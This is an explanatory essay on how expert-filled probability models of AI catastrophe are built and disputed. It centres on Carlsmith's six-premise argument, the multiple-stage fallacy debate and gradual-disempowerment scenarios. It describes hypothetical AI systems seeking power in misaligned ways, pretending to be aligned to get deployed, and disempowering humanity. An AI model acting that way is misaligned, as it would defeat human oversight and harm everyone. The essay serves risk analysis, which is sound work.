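# Structural and parametric disagreement in expert-filled models of AI catastrophe

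## Expert-filled risk models and two ways to disagree with one

An expert-filled risk model estimates the chance of a disaster from probabilities that experts supply by judgment, because there are no past cases to measure. Researchers use such models for AI catastrophe, which roughly means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The modeller splits the catastrophe into steps or causes, experts put a probability on each, and a formula combines these into one figure. Someone who rejects the figure may think one of the probabilities is wrong, which is a parametric disagreement. They may also think the modeller chose the wrong steps or combined them wrongly, which is a structural disagreement.

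No AI catastrophe has happened, so modellers can't estimate the probability of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. For such cases, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting probabilities from people who know the subject. These probabilities are degrees of belief, so an expert who answers 40% is reporting how confident they are, not an observed frequency. Modellers can start from that belief and revise it using Bayesian statistics as data come in, for instance from tests of a new AI system. The paper also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or to a theoretical risk that everyone around them is discussing.

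Researchers have published far fewer probabilities than scenarios for AI catastrophe. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, they now describe threats from AI in some detail but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them, and mostly express their uncertainty through narrative.

A basic rule of probability combines several judgments into one figure. If a catastrophe requires two events, A and B, the chance of both is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, written P(A) × P(B | A). If A makes B more likely, an expert who estimates B without supposing A will give too low a number, and the product will be too low. The rule extends to any number of steps, as long as each probability is conditional on all the steps before it.

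### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He released the paper in April 2021 and updated it in May 2022. He asks how likely humanity is to permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that nobody intended to put in charge.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith calls such a system misaligned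 when it behaves in unintended ways because something is wrong with its objectives. The misbehaviour he worries about is power-seeking.

The table gives his six premises in paraphrase. The short labels come from David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosopher's critique of the argument. Each credence is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Label | Credence | Running product |
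|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in misaligned ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) | Power-Seeking | 65% | 14% |
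| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power | Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He does not defend it in the report and invites readers with other forecasts to use their own number. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for much of the work people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do this work without amounting to an APS system.

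He had the most trouble with Premise 3. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but the premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, which is an easier standard. Developers also have reasons to hold back a system they do not trust. A system could pretend to be aligned to get deployed, but he thinks this is a fairly specific behaviour that needs a particular pattern of incentives, and people will be looking out for it.

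Carlsmith gives premise 4 a higher probability because, once premises 1 to 3 hold, people are probably deploying dangerous systems. He still has doubts because smaller failures would come first and prompt a response, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He lowers the probability to 40% for premise 5, since a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. Premise 6 is that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Carlsmith gives it 95% but says he has not thought about it very much.

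The product 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith does not claim much precision for it. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ran from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

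In the May 2022 update, he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He gave only the new total, so it is unclear what changed. In the six-premise model, only premise 3 or premise 5 could have brought the total above 10% alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Raising any other single premise to 100% leaves the product at 8% or less. He may have changed several numbers a little, or come to give more weight to routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

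Carlsmith gave a more recent estimate in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he joined the AI company Anthropic. He put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying the entire future of the human species. He attached no date to this estimate and did not connect it to the premises, so it does not directly update the 5%.

### Structure and parameters

Engineers who study accidents have notations for models like this. A fault tree starts from the accident and traces it back to its causes, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate lets the failure through only if every cause below it occurs, while an OR gate lets it through if at least one does. If two independent causes each have a 10% chance of occurring, the failure has a 1% chance through an AND gate and a 19% chance through an OR gate. An event tree runs the other way, from one initiating event, such as a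 reactor losing its coolant, to the outcomes that might follow.

A Bayesian network is more flexible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as a network whose nodes stand for events or states and whose arrows show how the probability of one depends on another. When analysts learn something about one node, they can update the probabilities throughout the network.

Carlsmith's argument, drawn as a fault tree, is a single AND gate with six inputs. This makes it a conjunctive model, in which catastrophe occurs only if every listed condition holds. In a disjunctive model, which has an OR gate at the top, any one condition is enough to cause catastrophe, so survival requires avoiding all of them.

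Six yes-or-no events can turn out in 64 combinations, so a Bayesian network that allowed any dependence among them would need 63 separate numbers. Carlsmith's AND gate needs six, because it follows only the path on which all six events happen. It leaves out, for example, the chance that misaligned systems take over although nobody had strong incentives to build them.

The structure of a model is what it contains (events, causes, outcomes) and the rules for combining these. A parameter is a number that someone enters into a given structure. Carlsmith's structure consists of the six premises, the definitions inside them, the 2070 deadline and the instruction to multiply his credences in the premises. Those six credences are his parameters.

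Others have divided the same worry into different claims. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, uses five claims, one of which covers both disempowerment and catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a separate precondition that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The review maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises but notes that the two sets are not identical.

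Carlsmith himself wrote a second, shorter version of the argument because he worried that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which would make a longer list of premises lower the estimate. The shorter version has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gives about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises makes no difference, because he adjusted his probabilities to be consistent across the versions.

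### Sorting four objections

Critics usually mix the two kinds of disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares disputes both the structure of Carlsmith's argument and its numbers, and thinks the 5% estimate is much too low.

The objection that premise 3 should be 90%, not 40%, is parametric. The objector accepts the events, their order and the multiplication, and replacing the one number raises the total from 5.1% to 11.6%. Someone who finds alignment that hard might also expect worse failures after deployment and want to change later credences too, but the disagreement would still be about numbers within an agreed structure. The same is true of the complaint that Carlsmith should have entered a range instead of a single value.

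The objection "a step is missing" looks structural, but it can mean two things that push the total in opposite directions. The objector may mean that catastrophe requires a further condition, such as governments failing to react to early, smaller failures. This condition would be another input to the AND gate. If Carlsmith had ignored it and it had a 50% chance, adding it would lower the total to about 2.6%. But he did consider it, as one of his reasons for doubting premise 4, so adding it should mean splitting his 65% into two factors, which leaves the total unchanged. The objector may instead mean that a whole route to catastrophe is missing. Carlsmith mentions some himself: people might build misaligned systems out of scientific curiosity, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power. These routes belong under an OR gate beside the original chain. An independent route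 with a 10% chance would raise the total to about 15%.

Both versions of the objection can be rewritten as parametric ones by building a larger model that includes the extra condition and the extra route. Carlsmith's original is the special case in which the condition has probability 1 and the route has probability 0, and the critic enters different numbers. This works because the two sides agree on what each event is and disagree only on how likely it is. But someone has to build the larger model first, because an expert given a form with six blanks has nowhere to enter a probability for anything else.

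The multiplication rule does not depend on the order of events in time, since P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) are the same quantity. The objection that "the steps are not successive" is therefore sometimes less serious than it sounds. If the premises overlap, or come true in a different order, the product is still right as long as each credence is conditional on the premises before it in the list. Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims, which is harmless for his purpose because he does not multiply them. Anyone who assigned a stand-alone probability to each of his six sentences and then multiplied them would have a different model from Carlsmith's, one that gives the wrong answer unless the premises are independent.

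A stronger version of the complaint concerns feedback. Carlsmith himself describes how a serious failure can lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, which change the odds of the next failure. A chain passes through each step once, so it cannot show this happening repeatedly. A modeller could add a separate node for each period, with arrows from one period's failures to the next period's precautions. The dispute would then be about numbers again, but about a great many that nobody has yet estimated.

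The objection "APS system is the wrong category" is the hardest to rewrite. Suppose a critic thinks the danger lies in large collections of narrow systems, none of which plans or has any strategic awareness. In Carlsmith's form, they can only register this as a low number at premise 2, which reduces the total, even though they may well believe the risk is higher than he does. If they accept the APS category as one danger among others, adding a route under an OR gate solves the problem. But a critic who thinks "agentic planning" does not pick out any definite class of systems cannot give a probability for premise 1, or for anything that assumes it. Setting a node to 0 or 1 does not help, because the two sides have not agreed on what the node refers to.

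A structural dispute can be restated as a parametric one if both sides would accept a larger model that contains each of their own as a special case. It stays structural if they define different events, which can happen even when everyone is filling in the same form. Thorstad points out that, under the usual definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Carlsmith's premise 3 is narrower, since it concerns only misaligned power-seeking, but it does not specify how much power-seeking is enough. A reader who counts small cases might give it 80%, and a reader who counts only attempts to take over the world might give it 20%. These two readers may still agree on how likely each kind of event is, in which case they have no parametric disagreement.

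Carlsmith acknowledges that people who dispute a premise may not have the same thing in mind. He says sharper definitions would make disagreement easier, though overly precise ones can rule out scenarios that ought to count. For premise 6, he tells readers to substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe if they prefer it. Someone who thinks a future without humans would be no loss can still use his structure by entering a probability near zero. But two readers who each enter 95% under different definitions have given probabilities for different events, and the average of their answers does not estimate the probability of either one.

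## The pessimists' objection: too few routes to catastrophe

Nate Soares filled in Carlsmith's model with a slightly different event in mind. In his 2021 *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he says he would rather use his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about than the APS definition. His category covers systems that can reason in chains long and deep enough to reach technologies that would let them kill everyone. His main example of such a technology is a nanomachine that spreads silently into every human bloodstream before it acts.

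Soares counts more things as planning than he thinks Carlsmith does. In his view, an AI system that can design a working nanomachine must already be choosing its steps for their effects on the world, even if it only produces a blueprint. He also gives strategic awareness little weight when he judges what a system can do. Carlsmith replied that he put strategic awareness into the definition because his argument that systems with very different goals would all seek power only works if they can see what power would get them.

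Soares answered Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version of the argument. He put 85% on people being able to build the AI systems it describes by 2070, 95% on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones, and 95% on the deployed systems disempowering humanity, which multiply to 77%. Most of the other 23% came from the chance that the technology takes longer than he expects. He then said that 77% seemed a bit too low, because he had probably been too cautious with his numbers and because some catastrophes would happen even if one of the premises were false.

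Some of the gap between 5% and 77% may come from the switch of category. Soares suspects it does for the third premise, where he was picturing more dangerous systems than Carlsmith was. But they also disagree about how the world works. Carlsmith expects early failures to frighten governments and companies into action. Soares expects few such failures, because he thinks a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage will usually be able to kill everyone too. He also expects people to waste any warnings they do get, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost about $10 trillion and which he predicted would not even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

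When Carlsmith asked which catastrophes his premises left out, Soares mostly had in mind accidental deployment, where a system that nobody would have chosen to release gets out anyway. Carlsmith could think of others, such as a world in which alignment is easy and people still get it wrong, but he did not believe such cases made up close to half of the risk. If they did make up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%. Soares reached 77% within Carlsmith's premises, without counting any of these cases, so missing routes explain little of the gap. Soares's larger complaint is that people who fill in a form like Carlsmith's tend to give numbers that are too low.

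### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares takes this complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how to make almost any event look unlikely by listing the stages it has to pass through, giving each one a probability and multiplying them.

His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to at most about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing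 the other two, while prediction market prices implied about 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that he and his colleagues had made "a big mistake", as Grindley reported in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors in multi-stage estimates. One is estimating the probability of a late stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Silver thought that if Trump got far enough, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop him, according to the excerpt in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). But if Trump gets through four stages, the party probably can't or won't stop him, so his estimated chances in the last two should rise. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to make this adjustment raise the later probabilities too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing it.

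People also avoid extreme probabilities. For the markets to be right, Trump must have had about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. A forecaster who gave those numbers in 2015 would have sounded badly overconfident. If experts avoid such numbers, a modeller can make the experts' overall probability as low as desired by adding stages.

The remaining error is to leave out other routes to the outcome and so treat an optional stage as necessary. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast, though Trump did win enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was Silver's last stage.

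Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so he avoids the crudest form of the first error, but Soares thinks he still commits the subtler form. Soares argues that if several premises have already come true, they probably share a common cause, which should make the later premises nearly certain. Carlsmith agreed that such causes could exist and suggested very sudden AI progress or general institutional incompetence. He had also been thinking of raising his number for premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage is more likely to be one where AI takes over completely. Raising it from 40% to 60% would bring the total to about 8%. But he saw no such link between how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

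Soares observes that people who avoid extreme probabilities to look reasonably unsure will put about 50% on every premise, which gives 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. He finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. This is weak evidence that the number of premises affects the answer, since a good estimate of 5% would lie there as well. Soares's own numbers are better evidence. He guessed that his answer would fall if he used the six-premise version, then gave its premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got 69%, eight points below his earlier answer, although he had not changed his mind about anything.

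Yudkowsky advises never estimating this way. He cited Jeff Kaufman's multi-stage estimate of whether cryonics will work (whether people frozen at death can be revived later) as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional, and that the alternative routes people had suggested to him were far less likely than the main one. He added that businesses multiply estimates for each step to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the total directly. He wanted more examples, both successes and failures, before anyone decided whether the method helps or hurts. That's a fair request, but a business can check its rates against past customers, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe.

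Carlsmith thinks that refusing to split a claim can also mislead people, because they may not notice how many separate things it requires. His example of a claim that forecasters should split is a prediction that on New Year's Day someone will be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after they win the lottery. He thinks every argument has a certain number of separate parts, and the skill lies in finding those and adding no more. In his view the argument about AI has about three: advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail at it and die.

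He had also written versions that phrase the premises as good news, for readers who think it rigorous to give any claim a low probability. Soares replied that these versions do not help with the fallacy, because any one piece of good news is enough for survival, so a reader who gives each piece a middling chance will conclude that survival is very likely.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and arrived at a 2.6% chance of extinction or a similar loss of control from misaligned AI. He estimated a 10% chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, a 70% chance that alignment happens by default, a 70% chance that people solve it if not, a 60% chance that they shut AI down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that AI would be unable to win. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage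 on the ones before.

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that saying so isn't enough. He imagines someone who asks, for each of the hundred years starting in 2026, whether humanity will survive superintelligence that year. This person knows nothing in particular about 2093 and gives it a safe-sounding 99%, as they do every other year, and so ends up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms meant this as a warning about putting default numbers deep inside a list of stages, but it also applies to pessimists, because a long list of things that must go right can make survival look unlikely, just as Silver's list made Trump's nomination look unlikely.

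### What has to go right

Soares proposes writing two lists, one of what catastrophe requires and one of what survival requires, and then reconciling the resulting estimates. His example of the second list has three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not Soares's own numbers, would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but said that the answer depends almost entirely on whether humanity needs all three. There is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, for example.

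Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a similar worry that the premises lead readers to think about whether a particular AI system, or set of systems, will take power. Lifland would rather think about how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody will deploy such a system. The difference matters most when there are many developers. If each of ten developers had an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that takes over, a reader who pictured one of them would think of 10%, but the chance that at least one would release such a system is about 65%. Lifland thinks that very high probabilities may therefore be correct, and that readers will avoid them because such numbers seem overconfident.

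Carlsmith agreed that safety requires such a state and that his report might have made this clearer. But he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because he would then have had to consider people misusing aligned AI, futures that are merely mediocre, and dangers unrelated to AI.

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, went through the premises and found that humanity could still be in danger when one of them failed. Like Carlsmith, he thought that people might build APS systems even without strong incentives. If alignment were easy but needed a little extra computing power, companies that aligned their systems might lose out to those that didn't. Easy alignment could also help someone set up a dictatorship, or let people lock in today's values for good. Larsen would prefer a tree with several conditions for success as well as for doom. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs.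 disjunctive risk models* likewise treats pure AND and OR models as simplifications, and gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone.

Only some of Larsen's cases show that Carlsmith's 5% is too low. Carlsmith's estimate was meant to cover a power-seeking system that somebody built out of curiosity, but not a dictator with obedient AI, because it concerned systems that nobody intended to put in charge. Including the dictator gives a higher number, but for a broader question.

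The fullest list of what must go right is in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which Soares posted under the name So8res. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. Soares thinks that ruin from misaligned AGI is more than 90% likely in our lifetimes. He wrote the post because people kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a narrow target called catastrophe, when he thinks survival is the narrow target. In shortened form, he thinks that:

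- There must be some way of using AGI that stops anyone from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it.
- That organisation must have time to build the system and align it, so it needs either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly.
- Governments must not flail around in ways that prevent this.
- Alignment researchers must have a central part in building the system, and must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must do much of this work before there is a real AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one while they finish.
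- The organisation must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, act on warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology.

Soares puts no numbers on these conditions and does not multiply them. He expects the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he concedes much of it. He grants that some conditions can make up for others, since a good enough technical solution might compensate for poor coordination. He also grants that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation that can meet one can probably meet others. He accepts that listing more conditions cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He rates that competence very low, citing mainly the US government's response to COVID-19. He says his whole argument could fail if humanity rapidly became much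 more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

The 90% figure therefore depends much more on this one judgement than on the length of the list. Someone who expected institutions to do far better could agree that every item is necessary and still expect humanity to survive.

Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, thought the post made a thin case because it lists what Soares believes must happen but gives few mechanisms or counter-arguments, so readers can only judge whether each item sounds plausible. Sempere also doubted the comparison with COVID-19, because he would expect the Department of Defense to handle a threat from AGI and considers it much more competent than those who handled the pandemic. A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger,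 who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human skill at Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He admitted that this was only a strong hint about what AI could do in the physical sciences.

Disjunctive arguments also have a problem. If any one failure is enough for ruin, then ruin must be likely even when everything else goes well. In Soares's example with three requirements, humanity would probably die even with 15 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and competent researchers. This is much harder to believe than the claim that an extra five years would help.

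In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist says that two dozen things will change once AI systems become stronger than people, and that nobody could get them all right at the first attempt. The other character calculates that someone who gave each of 24 independent steps a 95% chance would put overall success at only 29%, even if the true figure were 90%. By the same reasoning, nobody could build an AI that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to learn hands, birds and colour combinations as separate problems. Such systems exist because those problems are not independent. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, people who argue this way rarely write down numbers, and instead say that the case for something is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

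Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Success without dignity* that humanity might muddle through. He gives it a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and has no surprising insights. Roughly human-level AI systems might be easy to align. Aligned systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use them to help make later systems safe. He expects society to handle AI badly, but he thinks a flawed effort can still succeed, since most successful ventures, such as the eradication of smallpox, look terrible from up close.

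Putting the chance of survival above 10% contradicts putting the chance of ruin above 90%, but the two estimates could differ by only a point or two. Karnofsky's reasons suggest a larger difference. He thinks each of the main arguments against his picture is less than 50% likely to be right: that AI will quickly far outstrip its supervisors, that even human-level ability tends to bring ambitious misaligned goals with it, and that attack is so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could win. But the chance that at least one is right could be much higher. If they were independent and he gave each 45%, it would be 83%. He would need to say how much they overlap, and whether a takeover would follow if only one were right.

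A pessimist can also object that Karnofsky's luck would have to last. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* addresses people who expect business to continue more or less as usual, only faster. It argues that they are mostly imagining the early part of the change, and that muddling through is not safe without perfect safeguards.

### Catastrophes without a power-seeking AI

In Carlsmith's model, AI systems take power that nobody meant to give them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending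 makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most people lose their income and with it their influence over what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has much less reason to care what its citizens want.

People might try to use one system to repair another, for instance by passing laws to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could fail because companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Firms and governments that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that did not. People might stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrank towards zero. In a worse version, they would compete with AI systems for land and energy and could no longer afford necessities.

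Gradual disempowerment can leave humanity permanently without power, as in premise 5, even if premises 3 and 4 are false, because every AI system may do exactly what its owner wants and none has to seek power in a misaligned way. Carlsmith allows that a misaligned system could gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, but he still has in mind a system that seeks power. An expert who thought gradual disempowerment very likely, but the events in Carlsmith's model unlikely, would have to give low probabilities and would be classed as an optimist.

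Another route that Carlsmith leaves out is a slow build-up of smaller harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt event on a huge scale, with accumulative risk, in which many lesser disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these would end civilisation alone, but she argues that they could amplify one another, as a single failed power station can bring down a whole grid.

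Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate fits accumulating harms, because no particular harm is necessary and no single harm is sufficient. The outcome depends on how much damage has built up and how the harms interact, so the model would need a threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves both the threshold and the probabilities to other work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes the simpler approach of giving gradual loss of control its own pathway, which runs from generally capable AI to the displacement of human labour, and then to people who cannot afford what they need to survive. Most people want the first step, so the paper places most of the protection later, in how society brings AI into use and whether people's needs are still met.

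It is harder to say when a gradual loss of influence becomes an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and that they have permanently lost any realistic way of getting it back. More automation alone meets neither condition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be effectively irreversible, but that is a claim about politics over a very long time, and an expert could reject it while accepting the rest of their account. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress. A modeller who added this route beside Carlsmith's chain would therefore have to ask experts about each of its conditions.

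Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, put about 30% on a catastrophe that meets all six premises and 35% to 40% on any catastrophe caused by AI. The extra five to ten points have to cover misuse, accidental deployment and gradual loss of control, so routes outside the premises affect his estimate much less than the probabilities he gives the premises. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably give those routes a larger share, since they call the risk from gradual disempowerment substantial and argue that aligning individual systems will not remove it.

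Even if the missing routes add little to the total risk, policymakers have reason to consider them separately, because a measure against one can make another worse. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives access to AI as an example. Some scenarios favor restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties, while those in which a small group gains too much power favor spreading AI widely and making its use by governments and laboratories more transparent.

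## The skeptics' objection: disputed steps taken for granted

Skeptics think Carlsmith's 5% is too high. Some of them accept his six-premise structure but assign lower probabilities, which is a parametric disagreement. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Carlsmith published the reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a table of the reviewers' probabilities and main objections. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's objections can easily be expressed as lower probabilities for particular premises. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith that people would avoid trillion-dollar failures, which lowers the probability of premise 4. He also thought it plausible that if AI systems did take power, humanity should have given it to them anyway, which lowers the probability of premise 6.

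Other skeptics reject an assumption behind the premises. Some doubt that the most capable AI will be a single planner with objectives, or that such a planner would want power. Others think the model leaves out the institutions that decide how much power an AI system gets, or that nobody can put a meaningful probability on these events.

### Planners and objectives

In a long review published with Carlsmith's replies in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether "an AI system" was the right unit of analysis. Carlsmith's definition covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as engineering, but individual humans mostly don't do these tasks alone. Thousands of people with different skills have worked on the International Space Station, for example, using many separate pieces of software. A large collection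 of models that pass work to one another might take over such projects, and Garfinkel would bet on a good deal of this modularity.

In a loose network of models, the danger would depend more on how engineers connect the models than on how they train each one, and large institutions would be a better comparison than human minds. Garfinkel is more optimistic about this case, partly because keeping humans involved works better when no single model is trying to get around them. He suggested that Carlsmith focus on unified systems and treat loose networks separately.

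Carlsmith agreed that his abstractions could mislead here. Google is an agent in some sense, he wrote, but predicting its behaviour as if it were a very powerful human would often give wrong answers. He still cautioned against concluding that modular AI has none of the problems he describes. If engineers need machine learning for basic cognitive tasks, he argued, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the modules, where it is harder to control.

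Garfinkel's suggestion amounts to two chains joined by an OR gate, each with its own probabilities. Carlsmith could accept that model, so this part of the dispute can become parametric. Their disagreement about planning is harder to make parametric. Garfinkel counts a system as planning only if it uses simulations to improve its own way of acting, which a simple network with fixed weights could never do. Carlsmith counts any system that chooses an action by modelling the results, which a fixed network could do. They would therefore disagree about which systems are APS systems. Garfinkel said the most relevant evidence on whether planning emerges by itself would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think, and AI companies have since released reasoning models that do.

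Even a shared definition of planning might not divide systems neatly into those that plan and those that don't, because agency may come in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, reviews several kinds and levels of agency.

Garfinkel was also wary of the word "objectives". His example was a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and sometimes considers going to the gym before deciding to stay in. This person makes plans and understands what power is, but isn't what readers picture as a strategically aware planner. Garfinkel thought the word makes harmless behaviour sound precarious, as if developers had to strap thousands of rockets to an object without letting it fly off.

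Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and so does seek power when it takes little enough effort. Developers need a system that is as unthreatening as a couch potato but far outperforms humans at science, strategy and hacking. He granted that this may not be so hard, since many excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects. He also listed confusion about what "pursuing objectives" means among the most likely ways for his report to mislead. This confusion matters because premises 3 and 4 count only power-seeking that results from "problems with their objectives". Someone who thinks AI systems have habits but no objectives would not know whether a harmful habit counts, and a larger model built from the same terms wouldn't help them.

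Premise 3 also requires a single judgement of how hard alignment is. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the problem into parts, including judging a system's behaviour accurately, handling a system that works against its testers, and understanding its internal workings. Developers could do well at some of these and badly at others. The difficulty probably also depends on how capable the system is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still check what current models do by reviewing it directly, so nobody has really faced the problem of overseeing something smarter than themselves. An expert who expects alignment to be easy until systems are smarter than their overseers, and very hard after that, must average the two cases, and would probably answer premises 4 and 5 differently in each.

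The philosopher David Wallace gave another reason to doubt that the steps are separate. According to the table of reviews, he suspected that people would need to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system at all, so whoever made premise 1 true would already have solved much of the problem in premise 3. He was also skeptical that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data.

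Wallace can express this view by giving premise 3 a low probability, because that probability is conditional on premise 1. But readers who see only the number won't know his reason for it, so they can't tell how it should change with evidence. AI companies now shape their models' behaviour largely through training data and feedback. If they build APS systems this way, Wallace's grounds for optimism disappear and his probability for premise 3 should rise. A Bayesian network could represent this with a node for whether developers understand their systems' goals, and arrows from it to premises 1 and 3.

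### From goals to power

Carlsmith's main reason to expect misaligned systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will want it. Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report. Thorstad, in his review, wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%.

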